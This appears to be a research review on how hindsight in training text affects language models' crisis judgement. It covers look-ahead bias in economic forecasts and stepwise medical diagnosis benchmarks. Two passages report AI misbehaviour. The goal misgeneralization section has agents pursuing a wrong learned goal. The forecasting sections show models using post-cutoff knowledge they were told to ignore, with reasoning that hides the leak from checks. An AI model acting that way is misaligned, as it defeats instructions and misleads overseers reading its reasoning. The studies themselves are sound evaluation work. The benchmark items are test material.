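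There is some evidence that models are slow to revise their first ideas, but hindsight may not be the cause. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language models that issue commands to other software. After a command failed, the model's most likely next step was often to repeat it, even though that command had never been the most likely before. The paper attributes this to copying from recent text, so a model that sticks to its first idea in a crisis test might be doing the same. None of these experiments provides evidence about reversible steps.

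### Learning to value the wrong thing

In all four errors, the learner has the right aim but uses poor judgement in pursuing it. A learner could also acquire the wrong aim. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal condition: if two substantially different goals fit the training situations equally well, training may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

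Crisis accounts could leave that kind of ambiguity. Developers would want a model to aim for the best decision given the evidence. But outcome bias leads writers to praise decisions that turned out well, and they may praise the leader's speed and firmness along with the judgement. The model could then learn to value decisiveness for its own sake. Histories also praise patience when it worked, as in Kennedy's choice of a blockade, so the texts do not consistently favour decisiveness.

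A tester could tell the two kinds of error apart by giving the learner the probability of a leak and all the costs. A learner that had only misjudged the situation should then recommend an inspection. A learner that valued decisiveness might correctly calculate that an inspection has the lowest expected loss and still recommend evacuating at once. Poor arithmetic could produce the same recommendation, so the tester would also need to check the learner's competence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this with game-playing agents, checking that those that failed at the intended goal were still good at pursuing the wrong one.

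*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, a DeepMind model, had to evaluate mathematical expressions and ask for any missing values. When nothing was missing, it asked a question anyway, apparently because it had learned always to ask at least one. A model trained on accounts in which nobody asks anything might instead learn not to ask, but no one seems to have shown yet that a model can learn to value decisiveness from histories.

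### Why a model might avoid these errors

The theory assumes a learner that knows only the accounts and can only copy. A language model has also seen some records made at the time. If its training text contained enough situation reports, it should be able to continue one in the same way from the first lines. Douglas and colleagues draw on the idea that a model simulates a weighted mixture of all the people who could have produced the text so far, so a prompt that reads like a dispatcher's log gives more weight to dispatchers. Whether a model makes the learner's mistakes therefore depends largely on whether its training data contains enough news reports, meeting transcripts and troubleshooting chats, and on whether people who consult it in a crisis write in a similar way.

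A model may also be able to infer what an account leaves out. Ortega and colleagues note that delusions matter less when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, and a careful history quotes much of the evidence. A model also doesn't have to imitate the people it reads about. Histories and manuals can teach it that gas explodes, that detectors exist and what an evacuation costs. A capable model could calculate from those facts that an inspection is the best choice, even if no account mentions one. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) formalizes this idea with a learner that combines an expert's examples with assumptions about the cost of exploring.

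Copying is sometimes enough, because useful actions also bring information. The 2017 work on the dark room mainly concerned robots exploring and mapping unfamiliar spaces. Robots that had copied an all-knowing guide beat every standard rule of thumb on 8 of 10 sets of maps, because each move that made progress also revealed more of the space. Similarly, a fire crew that drives to the address can both help and find out what is happening.

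Practice is the best-supported way for a learner to overcome these errors. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the delusions and, in the limit, leads to the best possible decisions. They also saw improvement in simple games. In Swamy and colleagues' lever game, learners that trained on the consequences of their own choices matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. When Dai and colleagues rewarded a model for looking in the right place, it used the zoom tool on 87 per cent of questions. Developers already give language models similar practice after pretraining.

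Practice can still fail if the learner never tries the missing action. In the example of the four doors, Weihs and colleagues point out that a student that first copies the teacher may do worse in later practice than one that starts from nothing, because it would have to find a long code by chance. A language model has an advantage because much of its training text shows people asking questions and checking facts, and practice can reinforce those habits. But if it practises only on problems that come with all the facts, it gets no reward for asking questions.

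## Do language models let remembered crises override the facts they are given?

A language model trained on accounts of the autumn of 2008 has information about it that nobody had at the time. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to test language models as forecasters. They normally test a forecasting method by fitting it to data up to, say, 2005, using it to predict 2006, comparing the prediction with what happened, and then repeating the process for the next year. This isn't a fair test of a language model, because its training text already covers 2006.

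A model has *look-ahead bias* when it is asked to judge something as of a past date but uses knowledge of what happened later. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) defines the bias by comparing the model with an imaginary one trained the same way, but only on information available by that date. If the two would answer differently, the real model has look-ahead bias. In the paper's example, the imaginary model might rate the tone of a 2007 article about housing as optimistic, while the real one rates it as negative because it learned in training about the 2008 crash, which the article doesn't mention.

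A model can learn how an event ended without reading histories of it. In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and at one point the next day its shares were up about 318 per cent. News reports gave the outcome within hours, and later commentary repeated it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) point out in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that models absorb both in training. Look-ahead bias therefore shows that a model has learned how an event ended, but not that it has also picked up the distortions psychologists found in texts by people who knew the ending.

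### How to catch a model remembering

One way to detect the bias is to ask a model about something nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of calls between companies and their investors from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers. A model also picked the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. These results are hard to explain unless the models had memorised information about the outcomes, but the method misses knowledge that influences an answer less visibly.

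To measure recall directly, Gao and colleagues give the model a company's name and a date, but no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. "Don't know" is also an allowed answer. Their measure is the combined probability of "up" and "down". For Kodak on the day after the announcement, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Averaged over many companies, the combined probability fell almost to zero for dates in the year after the model's training cutoff.

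Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast share prices from headlines. Its forecasts were more closely related to the next day's returns where its recall was stronger, and this pattern disappeared after the cutoff. So memory affects forecasts that are supposed to rest on the headline. Testing whether memory can outweigh the evidence the model is given requires a case in which the two disagree.

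### Real figures with a false date

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, created such cases. Jia gave 15 models US economic figures for a single month and asked for eight investment hypotheses, each with a direction. A *bearish* hypothesis expects the market to fall. There were 258 sets of figures, one for each month from January 2005 to June 2026, and each contained the numbers as published at the time, without later revisions. Each set came in four versions:

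- The *revealed* version gave the date and other details that could identify the month.
- The *date-only* version gave the date but removed the other details.
- The *masked* version removed both.
- The *falsified* version combined the real figures with a wrong date, shifted by five and a half years.

Jia chose 11 crisis months in advance, from the financial crisis of 2008–09, the start of the pandemic in 2020 and the market slump of 2022. The 36 months of 2013, 2014 and 2017 served as calm ones. The basic measure is a gap:

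gap = share of bearish forecasts in crisis months − share in calm months

The *date effect* is the gap in the date-only version minus the gap in the masked version. For the falsified version, Jia calculated the gap twice from the same answers, sorting them by the false dates and then by the true ones. The *falsified-date effect* is the false-date gap minus the true-date gap.

Suppose a model gives bearish answers 70 per cent of the time when the false date falls in a crisis and 30 per cent when it falls in a calm year, a gap of 40 points. Sorting the same answers by the months the figures really came from gives 35 per cent bearish for crisis months and 40 per cent for calm ones, a gap of −5. The falsified-date effect is the first gap minus the second, or 45 points. A model that ignored the false date and recognised crises from the figures would tend to score below zero.

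| Model (year of its generation) | Date effect (percentage points) | Falsified-date effect (percentage points) | Months whose year the model could work out from masked figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (2026) | 33.2 | 38.5 | not measurable |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 23.7 | 34.6 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9 |
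| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 14.4 | 18.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash (2025) | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 25.6 | 31.1 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 16.7 | 24.2 | 96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 6.3 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | not measurable | not measurable | 5 |
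| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | −9.6 | not measurable | not measurable |

Both effects were too large to put down to chance in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. Neither effect was large enough to rule out chance in the 2024 models that Jia could measure, three for the date effect and two for the falsified date. When another month's figures were given a crisis date, the affected models tended to give the crisis forecast anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had the largest effect, at 49.5 points. In the most strongly affected models, between 86 and 100 per cent of answers mentioned the year of the false date, and up to 77 per cent referred to a recognisable event. The true year appeared in no more than 6 per cent of any model's answers.

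GPT-5.5 could work out the year from the figures alone every time (last column), so removing the date hid little from it. Its modest date effect (first column) therefore doesn't show that it relied less on memory than Claude Haiku 4.5, which could work out the year for only a fifth of the months.

Whether the models made a mistake is debatable, because the date was also one of the facts they were given. Someone who trusts it and knows what happened in October 2008 has good reason to expect a fall. The falsified-date test shows that when a date and a table of figures conflict, many models follow the date, and their answers seldom mention the conflict. A careful analyst would at least remark that the figures looked wrong for 2008.

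The effect also seems to depend on the story attached to a date. In the four models that Jia examined more closely, the date affected forecasts most where recall of the market's direction coincided with a crisis. Recall alone did not increase the date's effect. Llama 3.1 70B recalled the direction correctly for 68 per cent of the months before its cutoff, yet adding the date hardly changed its forecasts, so a model can recall how a crisis ended without that recall overriding the facts it is given.

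Jia could not identify why some models show the effect and others don't. Size does not explain it, because only the newer of two similar Qwen models showed the effect, though both use about 3 billion parameters at a time. Developers trained the newer models with different methods, but also on more recent text. Among the 12 models with a measurable memory boundary, the effect appeared in every model whose memory ended in May 2024 or later and in no others.

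A smaller test on the direction of US government bond yields gave similar results. The falsified-date effect was 62.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.3 for DeepSeek v4-flash, while the 13.8 points for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance. Running Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision cut its date effect from 19.3 points to 5.6, which could also be due to chance, but its falsified-date effect stayed at 15.4, so for that model at least, the falsified-date effect is more robust than the date effect.

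The main results still come from one task, with English prompts and US data. Jia recorded only the direction of each forecast, so a forecast of a mild dip counted the same as a forecast of a crash.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore what it learned about later events plainly had no effect when Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o. They told it to ignore all information after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 per cent, as it had in about half of all quarters. GPT-4o was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent for those between 2010 and its real training cutoff in October 2023. For quarters after the cutoff, it was right 40 per cent of the time, though that figure is rough because few such quarters had passed.

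Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a lower score would not have shown that a model had set aside the answers it had seen. The model might instead have been imitating a worse forecaster, and its answers alone can't show which it did.

The instruction partly works on other questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the questions were settled before every model's training cutoff, and the rest were settled after. The researchers scored each forecast by (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, so the later questions were barely harder, and models that fully followed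 the instruction should have done about equally well on both. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the difference between the models' scores on the two sets.

The instruction closed 91 per cent of the difference for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If so, famous crises are among the worst material for testing a model's judgement.

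Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. A check for forbidden information passed 98.8 per cent of the answers from models that had learned to reason at length, yet the difference between their two scores was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Most leaks were not obvious. In one of the obvious cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash was certain that a country would join NATO in 2023 and cited parliamentary votes that it was not supposed to know about.

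### November 2008, relabelled 2030

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at Russia's central bank, found a way to expose such hidden leaks. They gave models the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told the models to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any time after it. They then repeated the request with the same figures and limit, but gave the current date as 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed the limit should give roughly the same forecasts both times, because it isn't allowed to use knowledge of either date.

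The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, using Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed the test for all three economic measures. The differences were most noticeable around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the pandemic in 2020.

In November 2008 the interest rate was 1 per cent, growth 0.8 per cent and inflation 3.7 per cent. Given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. When the date was changed to 2030, they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher rates, prices and growth. Kimi-K2 often cited the financial stress it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued only from the figures, and Eliseev and Seleznev found its reasoning hard to fault until they saw it reach a different conclusion from the same figures dated 2030.

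Here the remembered story improved the forecast, because a recession had begun. Look-ahead bias usually makes a model look better than it is. Memory causes errors only when the remembered story doesn't match the facts the model is given, as in Jia's falsified version.

Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model in their test might react to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason, or misread the instruction and treat the current date as the limit. To check the first possibility, they set the limit at August 2025 and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts changed much less than in the main test, with some exceptions, such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the season.

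### Blurred memories and forgettable events

A model's memory of the figures can also include later revisions. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it for years. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first estimates. Its answers best fit a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. A model asked to reason as an official in 2008 may therefore start from numbers that the official never saw.

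Crane and colleagues also told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's growth surprise, the part that professional forecasters had failed to predict. A simple comparison showed no relationship. But after they controlled for current growth, past growth and the professionals' forecast, each extra point of surprise went with an estimate about 0.16 points higher in data since 1990, excluding 2020. They call this evidence preliminary, not decisive. In a later presentation, they suggested that the problem may shrink when users supply more data, because the model then relies less on its imprecise memory.

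Some tasks show little look-ahead bias. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had recent models and an older one, GPT-2 from 2019, rate the same texts about healthcare companies. If remembering what happened next had helped the recent models, they should have outperformed GPT-2 on texts from before their training cutoffs and lost that advantage on later texts. Their advantage in predicting share returns over one and three months was negligible before the cutoffs and did not shrink afterwards. The twelve-month results were inconclusive, and the sample left out companies that had disappeared by 2026. Still, the result fits the pattern that Li and colleagues found for business questions, since few people write retrospectives about a drug company's ordinary month.

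### A crisis that nobody has written about yet

Look-ahead bias can't occur in a new crisis, because the model has no memory of how it ends. Jia's results are consistent with this. For months too recent for each model to remember, adding the date changed the share of bearish forecasts by no more than 7.3 percentage points in either direction.

A model could still go wrong by treating a new crisis as a repeat of an old one that it resembles. None of these experiments tested that, because they supplied the old crisis's date as well as its features. The indirect evidence they offer suggests otherwise. Given the figures for November 2008 and the date 2030, the models did not settle on a repeat of 2008. The standard version of Qwen3.6-27B, with the dates masked, was no more bearish in crisis months than in calm ones. In these cases, the date rather than the figures alone seems to have prompted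 the models to recall the crisis. But people in a real emergency would tell a model far more than a few economic figures, and somebody might describe the situation as "another 2008". We don't yet know whether such a comparison would affect a model the way a false date does.

These cases suggest a different weakness, that a model without a remembered story may not recognise a crisis at all. But the figures may not have been enough to identify one. The Federal Reserve's committee had far more information in September 2008 and still left its interest rate unchanged.

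A model's good score on a past crisis is poor evidence that it will show good judgement in the next one. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. When they asked it to pretend that it was some day in 2019 to early 2023, its forecasts closely followed the large swings in inflation. Its forecasts of the real future were mostly inaccurate and changed little as inflation moved. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers gave it no recent data, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would use the facts of a new crisis.

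A fair test has to keep the outcome out of the model's training data. One way is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, though such models have so far been much smaller than the leading ones. The alternative is to question a model before anyone knows the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a test that collects models' estimates before each official economic release, and other researchers have asked models about ongoing wars.

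## How well do models decide when medical facts arrive one at a time?

In the economic tests, a model had to make a forecast from one table of figures. Doctors in an emergency department start with a complaint and a few measurements, choose what to find out next, and at some point have to stop investigating and treat the patient.

Medicine offers the closest test of the worry about hindsight because it produces both retrospective accounts and records made at the time about the same sort of event. Doctors write case reports for medical journals after they know the diagnosis, and they often choose cases because they are instructive. Hospital databases consist largely of records made during care, with a date and time on each blood test and scan. Most cases also end with a diagnosis, so researchers can score a model's answer against it.

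Nobody writes histories of ordinary patients, so a model is unlikely to remember how their cases ended. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, checked this by giving models the first half of the findings in real radiology reports and asking them to continue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 occasionally matched ten words in a row from the real report, but never from a randomly chosen report. The models may have seen some of this material before, but radiologists' frequent use of stock phrases could also explain the matches.

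### Taking the ending out of hospital notes

Most of these tests use MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, which does not include the patient's history as a doctor recorded it on arrival. Details such as when the pain began and what it felt like appear only in the discharge summary, which is written in hindsight.

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with hindsight in patient summaries when they built EDBench-CP, a test based on 9,302 real visits by people with chest pain. In one summary, the account of how the illness began already mentions a blood thinner for a possible heart attack and the test results that prompted it, so a model that started from this text would have little left to diagnose.

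A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrote each history as a clinician could have written it when the patient arrived. It was instructed to keep symptoms, risk factors and earlier illnesses, and to remove every test result, diagnosis and treatment from the current visit. It sometimes marked the text as clean when a sentence revealing this information was still there word for word, so a separate program searched every rewritten history for leaks and sent failures back to the model up to twice.

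| What the rewriting removed | Histories affected, out of 9,275 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test results from the visit | 8,356 | 90 |
| Treatments | 7,393 | 80 |
| Diagnoses | 4,754 | 51 |
| Outcomes | 1,349 | 15 |

This is a rare count of how much later knowledge gets into a routine type of retrospective account. Discharge summaries are supposed to include that knowledge, but anyone who used them to teach or test early diagnosis without first removing it would give away the answer about half the time.

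Deleting sentences cannot undo a writer's choice of what to mention. Wu and colleagues print one rewritten history of a man who turned out to have blood clots in his lungs. It still notes that he had no earlier clots and no recent travel or immobility, which doctors ask about when they suspect a clot. A careful doctor might well have asked him about these when he arrived, but a doctor writing after the scan had an extra reason to record the answers. The text doesn't show whether the scan result influenced what was recorded.

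Qwen3.8-27B also got the best score in the test. Having written the histories doesn't seem to have helped it, since all ten models scored about the same when they saw only the patient's details and the rewritten history.

The correct answers can contain hindsight too, because a discharge diagnosis may rest on tests done days later. Li, Guo and colleagues cut off the records of 154,834 emergency visits at the moment of admission and scored models against only the diagnoses recorded for the emergency visit. They then had another model check each of the 242,729 diagnoses against the record up to that point. It found direct evidence for 33 per cent and indirect evidence for 37 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent had no support, because they depended on later results or on records from other hospitals. A test that penalised a model for missing those diagnoses would be penalising it for lacking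 information it could not have had. The percentages are rough, because in a sample of 1,000 visits at least three of four experts agreed with the checking model 76 per cent of the time.

What counts as "known at the time" depends on which timestamp is used. The database records when staff drew blood or took a scan, and when the result became readable, typically 1.2 hours later for blood tests and 1.8 hours later for radiology reports. Li, Guo and colleagues mainly used the earlier time. When they switched to the later one, 19 per cent of the radiology reports dropped out and their best model's F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Anyone using a log from another field to reconstruct what people knew when they made a decision would face the same choice.

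### The same patients, with all the facts or only those requested

Giving a model the same patients twice is a direct way to measure how much worse it does when it has to ask for information. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, using 2,400 real patients who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. In one version, the model received all the information it needed at the start. In the other, it received only the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to diagnose.

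Accuracy fell from 58.8 to 45.5 per cent for Llama 2 Chat, from 67.8 to 54.9 per cent for Open Assistant, and from 65.1 to 53.9 per cent for WizardLM. The models often gave a diagnosis without asking for a scan of the abdomen, although scans were the most useful evidence for three of the four conditions.

These results are dated, because all three models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The models failed at much simpler tasks too. When given a blood result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised a low result as low only 26.5 per cent of the time. Once every two to four patients, the models also broke the rules for making requests, so part of the drop may reflect trouble following the procedure.

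Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They used 400 of their chest-pain visits and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Each model took the test in three ways. It answered from the opening information alone (score B), it requested evidence one item at a time and paid a listed price for each test (score G), or it received the whole record at once (score O). The share of the evidence's value that a model obtained by its own choices is then

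share = (G − B) / (O − B)

A model that scored 2 from the opening information, 4 from the full record and 3 when it chose what to order would have a share of one half. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74 per cent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 64 per cent and Google's Gemma-4-31B only 27 per cent. Gemma chose its orders poorly, although it could use a full record about as well as the best models and spent almost as much as ordering everything once would have cost.

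Even the best model was right on only about half the visits when it chose its own tests. Among the 139 patients with a diagnosis that could kill quickly, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a torn aorta, the models missed between 24 and 45 per cent. The miss rate depended less on the grading method than accuracy did. When Wu and colleagues compared a physician's grading of one set of answers with two versions of their automatic grading, accuracy varied by up to 12.5 points and the miss rate by only 2.2.

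Poor choices of tests explain only some of the failures. Of the cases that a model got wrong when choosing its own tests, it also got 45 per cent wrong when given the whole record.

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) reports a far larger gap on 188 difficult lung cases that unfold in three stages. At each of the first two stages, a model lists possible diagnoses and proposes tests, then sees only the results relevant to its plan. GPT-5.5's final diagnoses scored 0.30 for accuracy. When Cao and Chen replaced its interim diagnoses and test plans with specialists', the score rose to 0.88.

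They present this as evidence that models do well with complete information and badly when it arrives in stages. But a specialist's shortlist of diagnoses is a strong hint as well as a way to get better evidence, so only part of the gap comes from having to choose tests. The unaided scores are also odd, because Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.56, nearly twice GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5 had slightly higher recall (0.64 against 0.62), so it probably lost points by adding wrong diagnoses to the right ones. The scoring may favour models that give short answers.

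### Stopping too soon

Doctors use the term *premature closure* for settling on an explanation before gathering the evidence that could overturn it, a common error when facts arrive slowly. The theory predicts a similar error in a learner that has seen only accounts whose writers already knew the answer.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called OncoRounds to examine how well models decide when medical facts arrive one at a time. The test has 20 invented cases of blood cancer, each with three rounds covering a first appointment, a hospital stay, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model can request one piece of information per turn or commit to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

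The study tested 32 models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 68.1 per cent, and the average was 56.3 per cent. The score combines the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and the treatment. Models obtained 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, when they made fewer than two requests on average. The last round contained the genetic results on which the choice of treatment depended. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

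The models' scores understate how well they corrected themselves, because the required answer became more specific from round to round. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 212 were still wrong or incomplete in the last, and about half of those that began correct did not stay correct. In one case, this happened to 26 of the 29 models that began with a correct diagnosis. They had identified a bone-marrow disorder and rightly changed this to acute leukaemia when the evidence changed, but they didn't name the exact subtype, which treatment required. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

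Braitsch and colleagues name premature closure among the main errors in the models' written reasoning, along with fixing on a first impression and ending the search after finding one plausible answer. Those labels come from Claude Opus 4.6, which read 1,008 samples of reasoning and found an error in only 89. It was told to judge each error by what the model knew at that point and not by the complete case, which is a sensible guard against outcome bias. The fall in requests is much stronger evidence of premature closure than these few labels.

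They go further and conclude that the models' main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. OncoRounds can't establish that, because no model received all the facts at once. A model that didn't know why a genetic test mattered would also fail to request it.

Wu and colleagues found similar behaviour with real patients. When a heart attack damages muscle, the level of a protein called troponin rises in the blood over several hours, so one normal early result is weak evidence against a heart attack. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at one troponin result when three were available. They also took a normal result to rule out any heart problem. Some models ruled out a heart attack and then missed clots in the lungs and torn arteries because they never ordered the scan that would have found them. For patients who had clots, models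 were right 84 per cent of the time when they ordered the scan and 44 per cent when they didn't.

Requesting more evidence did not always help, however. In EDBench-CP, Lingshu-32B retrieved the largest share of the available evidence, 75 per cent, and had the lowest score. Qwen3.8-27B retrieved 52 per cent, spent the least and scored highest. OncoRounds showed the reverse pattern, and the origin of the cases may explain the difference. A doctor who invents a case mostly includes facts that bear on the answer, so each request is likely to help. Real chest-pain records contain a median of 68 laboratory results, many of them unrelated to the chest. An invented case resembles an account written with hindsight in this respect, because its author knew the ending when choosing what to include.

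Some models in the chest-pain test had the opposite fault and failed to stop. Hulu-Med-30A3, a model adapted for medicine, kept ordering the same tests after the record had shown no result for them. When it reached the 20-step limit, two-thirds of its steps were such repeats.

A checklist can prevent at least some premature closure. Cao and Chen turned 2,563 guidelines and reference documents into profiles of lung diseases, each listing the evidence needed for a diagnosis, the diseases it resembles and the conditions for settling on it. A program compared GPT-5.5's proposals with these profiles and added missing tests or alternative diagnoses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score for revising its diagnoses rose from 0.30 to 0.68 and its score for planning tests rose from 0.24 to 0.64, with no change to its training. When the program didn't check whether it was too early to settle on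 a diagnosis, the scores were 0.50 and 0.46. The guidelines are based on past cases, so here knowledge written down afterwards helped a model act before the answer was known.

### Doctors and models with equally little to go on

Both models and doctors lose accuracy when facts are missing. The best-known comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. One of its experiments used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and two attending physicians gave second opinions at three points: when the patient arrived and a nurse judged the urgency, at the first contact with a doctor, and on admission. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the model, according to *Can Humanlike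 Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026).

o1's lead was largest when patients arrived and the least was known. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reported from the paper that o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 per cent of cases (51 of 76 patients), compared with 55.3 per cent (42) and 50.0 per cent (38) for the two physicians. o1 and both physicians improved as more information came in. With so few patients the size of the lead is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that o1 was worse than a doctor at reasoning from limited evidence.

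The experiment has held up fairly well to criticism. In a sceptical letter, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd criticises another part of the paper but calls the emergency experiment well-engineered. The main objection is that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time, as Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model never chose a question or a test. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that language models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates" but poor at other parts of the work, such as examining a patient or calling other people to investigate.

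Most models also beat doctors in EDBench-CP, where they did have to choose. Four Chinese emergency physicians worked through 307 of the visits and scored 2.70 on average. Six of the nine models tested on the same visits scored higher, and the best scored 3.41. But the physicians read machine translations of American records, and each had a different set of patients. They missed 34 per cent of the dangerous diagnoses overall, with individual rates from 26 to 50 per cent, so the result depends heavily on which doctors took part.

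Li, Guo and colleagues had one clinician diagnose 1,000 patients from the same text the models received. For diagnoses with direct support in the record, the clinician's recall was 68 per cent, GPT-5.5's was 77 and Claude Opus 4.8's was 83. All three had low precision, between 17 and 27 per cent, because they listed several possibilities when the record usually named one or two.

The clinician found 78 per cent of cases of six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis, and 44 per cent of the clinician's warnings matched a recorded diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 found 75 per cent, but only about a quarter of their warnings matched. In a sample of 200 patients, Claude Opus 4.8 warned of at least one of these conditions for 46 of them, and the records listed one for 14. When asked for a list of diagnoses, the models raised more alarms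 than the clinician did, so they weren't settling on a diagnosis too early.

Li, Guo and colleagues also conclude that models without special training mostly copy diagnoses that the record already names. The supporting figures are hard to accept, because the paper reports recall of no more than 65 per cent for diagnoses named in the text and 31 per cent for the rest, but overall recall higher than either figure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

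The best evidence that a model can choose well which facts to gather comes from MIRA, a system described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026). MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record, where it questions the patient, orders tests and plans treatment. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that it had more than 85,000 options and that its developers tested it on over 500 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that MIRA matched or exceeded physicians.

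A second AI played the patient and answered from the medical record, which makes the conversation tidier than a real one. It also raises the problem that Wu and colleagues encountered, because a record that includes a discharge summary contains answers that no patient could have given on arrival. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the physician Eric Topol sees many reasons to treat the findings as preliminary.

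Results were less favourable in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, in which seven models rated how urgently 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital needed care. The two best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same rating as the hospital's doctors 61.7 per cent of the time. The doctors had rated patients as they came in, so hindsight did not affect their ratings. For the same reason, those ratings can't show who was right when a model and a doctor disagreed.

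### Can all of this be true together?

o1's success at triage is compatible with the failures in OncoRounds, because the two results involve different skills. A model could easily be better than most doctors at one and worse at the other. Someone reasoning from few facts needs to know which illnesses commonly cause a complaint, and language models have read a great deal about that. Someone choosing the next test has to work out which result would change the decision and recognise when no further result would change it.

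The chest-pain test supports this explanation. The ten models performed similarly when given only the opening information. They differed more when interpreting a full record, and they varied widely in how much of the full record's value they could obtain by choosing their own tests.

| Study | Cases | Who chose the facts | Most recent models | Comparison with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | 2,400 real | The model, or nobody (all supplied) | Llama 2 versions | Models clearly worse, even with all the facts |
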